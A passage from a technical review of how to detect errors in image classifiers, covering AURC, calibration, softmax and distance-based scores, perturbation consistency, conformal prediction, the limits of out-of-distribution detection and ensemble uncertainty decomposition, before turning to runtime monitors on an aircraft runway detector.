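AURC penalises confident errors heavily. If the wrong answer in fourth place had the highest confidence instead, the AURC would more than double, to 0.324, because the risk in the first row would then be 100%. A newer measure, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all ten inputs instead of by the number of accepted inputs, so the same change would raise it only from 0.10 to 0.13.

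A more accurate classifier tends to have a lower (better) AURC even if its confidence score ranks errors no better. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) avoided the measure for this reason in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. An engineer choosing a classifier and a score together may still prefer AURC, because both affect how many errors get through.

### Scores from separate fields in one test

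Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, used AURC to compare scores from different research communities that were all supposed to catch a classifier's errors. They argued that research on OOD detection had departed from that purpose, and that most tests covered only a few of the ways a classifier can fail. Their tests included errors on ordinary images, new classes, and known classes under changed conditions. The changed conditions included corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of a class, and images from another site, such as a different hospital.

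The comparison covered three families of score. Some measure the uncertainty in a network's outputs, some come from a component that learns to predict errors, and some measure whether an input fits the training distribution. The image collections ranged from CIFAR-10 and house numbers to wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. The plain softmax score did best across many settings taken together, but another score can still be better for a particular classifier and kind of failure.

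Bernhardt and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with medical images. They compared nine scores on six collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included softmax, ensembles, several Bayesian methods, and two that use internal features, TrustScore and ConfidNet. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. ConfidNet is a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true label.

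No score consistently beat softmax, and the researchers found the same when they repeated most of the comparisons with two other architectures. Ensembles were usually more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at distinguishing their errors from their right answers. TrustScore did well on some collections and badly on two where the network's features separated the classes less clearly. Softmax was still far from adequate. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every collection, but a monitor using it that wrongly rejected 20% of the right answers still missed a large share of the errors on most collections.

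Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that neither OOD detection nor calibration is a reliable proxy for error detection. They did not measure OOD detection themselves but relied on earlier studies, and the scores those studies had found better at OOD detection were no better at finding errors in their tests. Most of the test images came from the same sources as the training images, but one collection of tissue slides took its training and test images from different clinical centres.

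### Why calibration is not enough

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups n answers into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) · | accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ) |.

A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are equal. But every answer has the same score, so any threshold accepts all of them or none, and the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

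Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the opposite case. They gave 10,000 answers different chances p of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model's confidence was p, and another's was 0.9 + 0.1p. The second was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.45 compared with 0.02 for the first. Both ranked the answers in the same order, so both had an AUROC of 0.82. Even the first model, whose confidence was the exact chance that each answer was right, could not do better, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong three times in ten, and no score can predict when.

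Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides a classifier's raw output for each class by a constant chosen on held-out data. With two classes, this cannot change how the softmax scores rank the classifier's answers, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking very little. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but did not bring selective prediction any closer to a perfect ranking. Ensembles improved the ranking in those experiments because they changed the order of the answers.

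Calibration is still useful when a person or another program needs an actual probability, for example to compare the harm of a mistake with the harm of abstaining. It also makes a threshold easier to choose.

### Scores that repeat what softmax already measures

A classifier is trained to give the true label a high probability, so its softmax score is already an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. An input's distance from the training data measures something different, and helps catch errors only if it contains information about them that the softmax score lacks.

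In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested this on five ImageNet classifiers, comparing softmax with 19 other scores. The test images were drawings and other renditions of known classes, corrupted photographs, and natural photographs chosen because classifiers often misclassify them. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors by three of the networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other two are convolutional.

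| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| ReAct | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.664 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (softmax combined with a distance) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing at catching the vision transformer's errors, because it tended to rate wrong answers as more typical than right ones. It was much better on the convolutional networks, so a distance that works with one architecture may fail with another.

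Shin and Kim then looked for a distance that would add information to the softmax probability. Measuring an image's distance from its predicted class, instead of from the whole training set, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax. The distance from the predicted class mostly measured how clearly the network separated the classes, which the softmax probability already reflects.

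Their own method, CANARY, removes the directions in which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures each image's distance from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then adds the result to softmax with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images. CANARY matched or beat softmax on excess AURC in 382 of 385 pairings of network and shift. An earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, which also combines scores, did so in 289. CANARY's gains were small on the strongest networks and largest where softmax was weakest.

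Shin and Kim also explain why softmax should miss some errors. On ViT-B/16, a network with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave the softmax score almost unchanged. But this is true of any single number computed smoothly from 768 features, including a distance. They acknowledge that their argument shows only that another score could contain information that softmax misses.

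*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested one classifier with ten classes and found that a combination of feature distance and two confidence scores, softmax and entropy, detected errors less well than confidence alone. The two confidence scores ranked the images almost identically, so using both added practically nothing.

Li and colleagues keep the two scores separate, and their system accepts an answer only if the OOD score and the confidence score are both above their thresholds. The OOD score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. One of their measures uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. By that measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because the second threshold can be set to reject nothing. In use, though, an engineer has to choose both thresholds in advance.

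### Whether an answer survives a small change to the image

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and see whether the label changes. A label that flips after a two-degree rotation seems less trustworthy than one that doesn't. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the top probability moves.

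On unaltered images, consistency was worse than softmax for every type of network they tested.

| Networks | AUROC for errors, softmax | AUROC for errors, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute for the first group. Adding it to a model that already used the network's confidence made practically no difference.

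The explanation involves the margin, which is the gap between the two largest raw class numbers. Suppose "cat" has 7 and "dog" has 4, a margin of 3. To flip the label, a change to the image has to close that gap, for example by moving both numbers to 5.5. In general, if γ is the margin and Δ is the list of changes in all the class numbers, a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squares. In the example, that length is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12, and √2 times this is exactly 3.

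Since the margin comes from the original image, consistency can add information only if wrong answers move more than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found that, within the groups, the size of the movement detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Images whose labels flip mostly have small margins, so the network's confidence already ranks them low.

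The altered images are more useful for improving the estimate than for measuring disagreement. When Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, the AUROC on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0.920 to 0.939. A monitor can therefore outperform softmax, although softmax is a strong baseline.

Consistency also helped when image noise had made the network overconfident. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, checking how blurring affected the network's answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But a model that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images when it was trained only on other kinds of corruption. It needed labelled examples of similar noise, which engineers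 often don't have.

### Confident errors

Overall rankings of confidence scores give little information about how well each score finds the errors that matter most for monitoring, those above the monitor's threshold. Kalita and Singh looked at answers with a softmax probability of at least 0.9. Each test had about 600 such answers, and 15 of them were wrong, so a user who rejected everything below 0.9 would still accept all 15 errors. The share of altered copies that kept the same label was no better than guessing at finding these errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. The margin had an AUROC of 0.773.

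Some confident errors come from a change in how common the classes are. Kalita and Singh tested classifiers of retinal scans on data in which drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen images. Its wrong answers on these images were as stable under small changes as its other answers, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the errors.

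They reproduced the effect with CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set, but it gave an average of 82% of the altered copies of these images the same label as the original image. Correcting the network's outputs for the true class proportions reduced the mismatch between accuracy and consistency in both experiments, but did not eliminate it on the retinal scans. The correction also requires knowing or estimating those proportions.

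Adversarial attacks are designed to cause confident errors. At the smallest attack strength Kalita and Singh tried, the softmax score separated ordinary images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, because the attack made the network more confident in the wrong class. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83. When the attacker also tried to keep the new label stable, detection by consistency fell far below chance, but only 6–9% of those attacks changed the network's answer.

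Architecture affects how confident a network is when it fails. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three networks that outline tumours in liver scans. When they failed completely, two of the networks had an average top probability of 0.41–0.46, low enough for a threshold to catch the failures. The third, a transformer, averaged about 0.98 while outlining the wrong structure.

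CANARY cannot catch every confident error either. Shin and Kim point out that an image can be typical of the wrong class in every feature the network computes, and then no distance between those features will show that the image is unusual. A monitor would need information from outside the network to catch such an error, such as readings from a second sensor.

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested failure detectors on a deployed model with scans from 73 sites in eight countries. Detectors that needed their own training did best, unlike in the classification benchmarks. Choosing a threshold is also difficult because, according to the paper, it requires examples of both successes and failures from the place where the model will run. Failures of a good model are rare and slow to find by hand, and an update to the model may make the old threshold unsuitable.

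### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label and controls how often the set leaves out the true one. This guarantee does not depend on the classifier being accurate or calibrated. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true label. A high value means the true label surprised the network.
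3. Choose an acceptable failure rate β. Sort the n values and take the m-th smallest as the threshold q, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every label whose value, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

With 99 images and β = 0.1, m is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives a new photograph 60% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 10% for "deer", the set is {cat, dog}.

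The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − β if the new image and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new image's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the set misses the true label only if that value ranks in the top ten.

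Conformal prediction can satisfy the guarantee even with a bad classifier, but the sets will be large, which makes the problem visible. If a network has learned nothing about ten equally common classes, like the one trained on random labels, its sets must contain about nine of the ten labels on average.

The 90% is an average over images, and the rate can be much lower for individual images or groups. Suppose 95% of images are of common kinds, and their sets contain the true label 94% of the time. For the other 5%, which are of rare kinds such as hairless cats, the sets contain it only 14% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14, or 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets usually omit the true label for rare kinds.

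A set with only one label is not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time either. Suppose the sets miss the true label for 100 of 1,000 images, and 800 of the sets contain a single label. All 100 misses could be among those 800, making 12.5% of them wrong. A monitor that accepts an answer whenever the set has one label would then accept all 100 errors.

Kalita and Singh used the same method to guarantee instead that small changes to an image will not flip its predicted label. They measured √2 · ‖Δ‖ on a calibration set, took a high quantile as the threshold, and certified any new image whose margin exceeded it. The method needs no true labels because it depends only on how far the network's outputs move. With β = 0.05, it certified 23% of images on average, and almost none of their predicted labels flipped. The guarantee does not cover correctness, although the network was right on 98.9% of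 the certified images and 82.6% of the others.

Both guarantees depend on exchangeability, so they no longer apply once the distribution changes. If one image in ten comes from a class the network has no label for, no set can contain the true label for those images, and the overall share of sets that contain it drops from 90% to 81%. For known classes under new conditions, the network usually gives the true label a lower probability than it did on the calibration images, so the old threshold excludes it too often. In Kalita and Singh's tests of the stability certificate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, none of the certified labels flipped, but the method certified fewer than 1% of the images.

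## ImageNet classifiers used to recognise images from outside ImageNet

The maximum softmax probability is fairly good at ranking a classifier's errors below its correct answers. Engineers also use it, along with distances between features, to recognise images from classes the network has no label for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues argue that nobody should expect this second use to work with an ordinary classifier. (This is not the Li who combined an OOD score with a confidence score.) Their argument also matters for error detection, because a classifier is always wrong about an image from a class it has no label for.

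### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to separate its own classes. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish cars from trucks and can compute two numbers, a and b, from each photograph. The first, a, is about −5 for cars and 5 for trucks. The second, b, is about 10 for anything made of metal, including both cars and trucks, and 0 for anything with fur. The network can classify every vehicle from a alone, and nothing in training leads it to keep b. If it discards b, its last layer represents a photograph of a dog with a = 5 just as it represents a truck. No score computed from that layer can then distinguish the two, although a person can easily do so from the photographs.

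*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows mathematically that a linear model produces almost identical features for a familiar and an unfamiliar image when the two differ only in directions that do not separate the classes.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a ResNet-18 trained to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. Scores based on the network's output can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

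### The best detector that the features allow

A network trained on ImageNet has to separate 1,000 classes, so it learns many more features than one trained on three classes. Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They took out-of-distribution (OOD) images from ImageNet-OOD (the 637 new classes described earlier), Textures (close-up photographs of patterns and surfaces) and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species).

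To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained an oracle for each network and out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both ImageNet and OOD images, which a real monitor would not have. Even the oracle could not fully separate new images in the harder OOD sets from new ImageNet images. They attribute the remaining error to ImageNet and OOD images having indistinguishable features.

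The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it also includes features irrelevant to the difference between OOD and ordinary images. Suppose a network has 768 independent, normally distributed features, and the OOD images differ from ordinary ones by three standard deviations in only one. A distance that uses only that feature has an AUROC of about 0.97. The distance over all 768 has an AUROC of about 0.56, because random variation in the other 767 hides the difference.

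When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for each OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the chosen directions did not transfer to other OOD sets. The 32 that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the directions therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like. Two existing methods for discounting irrelevant features gave the transformers little or no improvement.

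Larger networks did better, but performance improved slowly with size. With the largest, a vision transformer called ViT-G/14 that had trained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the practical scores were lower still. Some networks also improved because their earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, so the test images were not entirely new to them.

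Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible for any method based on features. Their oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's features. A more flexible detector might separate the same features better, and earlier layers may keep information that the last one has lost.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between oracles and practical detectors on other benchmarks. It also found that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training set among its OOD images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some apparent detector failures are caused by errors in the benchmark.

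### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

Softmax, entropy and similar scores measure how unsure a network is about which of its labels to choose. The goal of OOD detection is to tell whether an image came from a different source, which can be clear when the label is not, and vice versa. A network may be unsure how to label a typical ImageNet photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug, because two labels fit. It may also confidently label a close-up of striped fabric from outside ImageNet as some striped object.

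Li and colleagues found both problems in practice. They tried to use the networks' uncertainty to separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet images that people had given more than one label, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. On the "striped" images in Textures, every output-based score they tried performed about as well as guessing.

They then tested 14 networks on all three OOD sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. On average, the softmax score accepted 66.5% of the OOD images, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy scores each accepted more than 60%. The table shows the share that the softmax score accepted for four of the networks.

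| Network | ImageNet-OOD accepted | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% |
| ViT-G/14 | 56% | 48% |

Only some of these failures matter for an error monitor. Accepting the striped fabric lets an error through, but rejecting the desk photograph may be sensible because the network is less likely to assign the photograph its dataset label.

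The same distinction matters in a test with language. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model, trained on a dataset called Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on test pairs from that dataset. At the score thresholds that accepted 95% of those pairs, 95–96% of pairs from SNLI, which consists of image captions, were also accepted, as were 83–88% of pairs from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. (The QNLI range is from the paper's table; its text gives a higher figure.) The scores therefore failed to identify which dataset a pair came from. But SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the model could still be right about many of the captions, and a monitor should accept those correct answers.

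### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

One response is that softmax measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. An ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights, offers a way to separate uncertainty from ambiguous data (aleatoric) from uncertainty about which model is right (epistemic). Let p_θ be the list of class probabilities from the network with weights θ, and let E be the average over networks. With entropy measured in bits, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, the standard formula is

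H(E[p_θ]) = E[H(p_θ)] + I(Y; θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. E[H(p_θ)] is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The remaining term, I(Y; θ), is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the label Y and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

The table applies the formula to two networks that have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

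| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average probability of "cat" is 50% in both of the top two rows, so a softmax score computed from the average cannot distinguish them, but the formula can. Two networks that both assign 50% agree that the image is ambiguous, while two that assign 90% and 10% classify it differently despite being trained on the same data.

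Bayesian methods reach the same formula from a different starting point. They begin with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, and update it on the training data to get the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units while the network is in use and treats each resulting network as a sample from the posterior. The members of an ensemble can also serve as samples.

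Ideally, the samples agree where the training data constrain them and disagree elsewhere, so that a high epistemic part marks unfamiliar inputs.

### Networks that agree and are all wrong

In the example of cars and trucks, every member of an ensemble can classify the vehicles from a, and none of them needs b. Shown the dog with a = 5, they all answer "truck" with high probability, and the epistemic part is close to zero. They share their data, architecture and training method, so they can easily share a blind spot. (Ensembles of safety classifiers come up in a later case.)

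More data usually makes the agreement stronger. In simple statistical models, the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. An estimate of how often a fair coin lands heads has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points after 100 flips and 0.5 after 10,000. Li and colleagues used a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights. They argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right quantity for OOD detection, because it would vanish with unlimited data even though images of new classes would still exist.

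That argument assumes that the training data eventually determine the weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Inputs are of kind 0 or kind 1, but every training example is of kind 0, and a fresh coin flip decides its label. All inputs of kind 1 share one label, which a single hidden coin flip decided in advance. An ideal reasoner therefore has one bit of uncertainty about the label of a kind 1 input, and under the formula, all of it is epistemic. A million more examples of kind 0 would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single example of kind 1 would remove it.

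The example shows that the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual definition, which says that epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty more data would remove. Young therefore distinguishes between uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove and uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. In practice the difference can be a matter of degree, because the training source may supply examples of kind 1 only very rarely, as with the hairless cats.

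So an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considered the right alternatives could remain uncertain about unfamiliar inputs no matter how much data it had, but trained ensembles are not ideal reasoners. Young proves that in some training regimes the disagreement between an ensemble's members falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In other regimes, which are closer to how an ordinary ensemble is trained to fit one dataset exactly, the disagreement comes from the random initial weights, and its size depends on a training setting that the engineer chose.

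### Disputes over the split

Even where the formula applies, its two parts do not behave as separate quantities. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. The paper concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly.

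Some of the overlap comes from arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network gives "cat" 100% and another gives it 90%. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. With two networks and two classes, 0.05 is the largest epistemic part possible for that total. When networks are confident, the formula therefore assigns most of the uncertainty to the data, whatever its real cause.

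Christensen and colleagues also trained networks of 4 million to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three classes from each to use as OOD images. In larger networks, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric part often detected the missing classes better than the epistemic part did. OOD detection still improved with size, so a smaller epistemic share does not by itself mean worse detection. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again but required training and running more networks.

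The epistemic share of uncertainty also depends on whether uncertainty is measured with entropy or variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance, partly because mutual information is not always highest under complete ignorance. For the two networks that give "cat" 90% and 10%, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic, or 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy formula.

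A more basic criticism is that two categories are too few. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several things, including how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, and how well the model performs. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives examples from a problem where the true probabilities are known. A flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing it closer to those probabilities. Networks with only one or two hidden units were too uncertain. More data did not help, so the usual definition would attribute the excess uncertainty to noise in the data, but adding hidden units removed it.

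*Subjective Risk Decomposition* describes a reply by Sale and colleagues (2026) that defends the split. They hold that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated set-up, such as a fixed model that can get more data. On this view, the criticisms apply to particular formulas and leave the distinction intact. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) offers some evidence for the split. In a model built to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately, the epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions, while the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity in the inputs and was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. An epistemic estimate can therefore help to catch errors in some models, even if it does not identify where an input came from.

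### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

If a classifier has no reason to learn what separates its classes from everything else, an obvious remedy is to give it one. Outlier exposure adds images from another collection to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. The network minimises

average of ℓ(f(x), y) + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u),

where ℓ is the usual loss, x is a training image with label y, and x′ is one of the added images. The target u gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each with ten classes, and α sets how much the added images count.

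Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way. It became better at detecting new classes in most of the datasets they tried, but not MNIST digits, probably because the added photographs looked nothing like digits. Its accuracy fell on ordinary test images. It also fell by more than 10% on known classes under changed conditions, such as noise, blur or a different source of photographs, because a network that has learned to be unsure about unusual images loses right answers as well as wrong ones.

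Another remedy is to add an extra output for "other". The network then doesn't have to assign every image to a known class, but it still has to learn what "other" means from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method suits cases where engineers know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be, such as a factory where the same few foreign objects keep appearing. It is less suitable for self-driving cars, which may encounter a different unfamiliar object each time.

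Adding the softmax score to the feature-based Mahalanobis distance, so that the method used both outputs and features, helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Density models

A density model needs no labels, and its estimate p(x) of how likely an input x is under the training distribution seems to be exactly what an OOD detector needs. But whether x came from elsewhere also depends on how likely x is under the other source, and the quantity that settles the matter is the ratio

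p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose in-distribution numbers follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD numbers follow N(2,1). A perfect density model gives 2 and −2 the same score because the in-distribution density is the same at both. Yet 2 is about 7 times as likely under N(2,1) as under N(0,1), while −2 is about 400 times less likely. Ranking numbers by their true in-distribution density gives an AUROC of 0.855.

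A better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Suppose the model is now N(μ,1), with μ free to vary. It fits the data best at μ = 0. When μ is far below zero, the model fits the data very badly, but every larger number then counts as less familiar, and the AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest that any score can reach here.

The example depends on knowing where the OOD numbers lie. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the badly wrong model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the true density would still have 0.855. The true density remains a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where the OOD numbers will lie.

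Density models fail worse on images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal as Ji and colleagues, with models rating house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that ordinary probability explains this. If the training data follow N(0,1) and the foreign data are bunched tightly around 0, the foreign data have a higher average density under that distribution. House numbers seem to fit this pattern, since their pixel values have about the same average as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less.

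A point can have high density even when no training examples lie near it. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it.

Detecting unfamiliar images also depends on which differences a model tracks. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that tracks breeds will assign a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat, which doesn't help it detect a horse. Newer models still miss some unfamiliar images. A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet to restore noisy images detected iNaturalist images reasonably well, but it restored many Textures images so accurately that its error did not mark them as unfamiliar.

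Zhang and Wischik accept that OOD detection can work. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistics, the best possible score for telling two distributions apart is the ratio of their densities. Many successful methods approximate this ratio by using a stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution, such as a broad collection of other photographs or a measure of how far an image compresses. The quality of the detector then depends on how well the stand-in matches the OOD images it actually receives, as with outlier exposure.

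### The case for OOD detection

Researchers have good reasons for wanting OOD detection. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call detecting distribution shift a key capability for safe deployment, and Hodge and colleagues describe new classes as a gap in a system's knowledge that someone has to identify. Defining the task carefully also brings it closer to catching errors. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines OOD detection as estimating the probability that none of the network's labels is right, so the brightened cat in the first case is not something to detect.

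Existing detectors also work better than the results of Li and colleagues might suggest. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different methods. They measured how well each detector separated OOD images from ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, and from those it had misclassified. They also measured how well each detector separated the correctly classified ImageNet images from the misclassified ones. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors.

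| Detector | OOD vs correctly classified images | OOD vs misclassified images | Right vs wrong answers on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

KNN measures an image's distance to the nearest training images in the last layer's features. GRAM uses statistics from many layers, early and late, and it separated OOD images equally well from in-distribution images the classifier got right and from those it got wrong. A method that detects where an image came from should behave this way, and the result suggests that earlier layers keep some of the information that the last layer discards. The same behaviour meant that GRAM did no better than guessing at finding the classifier's errors on in-distribution images.

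These averages include some easy tests, such as telling ImageNet photographs from handwritten digits. The results varied most with the kind of OOD set, but they also depended on how well the detector suited the network's training method. Some of the best detectors worked well with the standard training method, which their designers had probably used when developing them, and much less well with newer ones. More accurate networks were generally better at OOD detection up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the standard ResNet-50. Above that level, detection got slightly worse as accuracy increased.

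## Three monitors on an aircraft runway detector

An aircraft's instruments measure its position and angle, so an onboard monitor can check this flight data as well as the camera image and the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors on one network that finds runways. One monitor checks the flight data, one checks the image, and one checks the network. The researchers judged each monitor by whether it rejected the network's errors. Two of the researchers, Guérin and Delmas, had earlier simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

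### The landing task

In vision-based landing, a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. Dario and colleagues studied the first step, finding the runway. They used YOLOv5-n, a small network suited to real-time use, which draws a rectangle around the runway and gives the rectangle a confidence score. The system ignores rectangles that score below 0.695.

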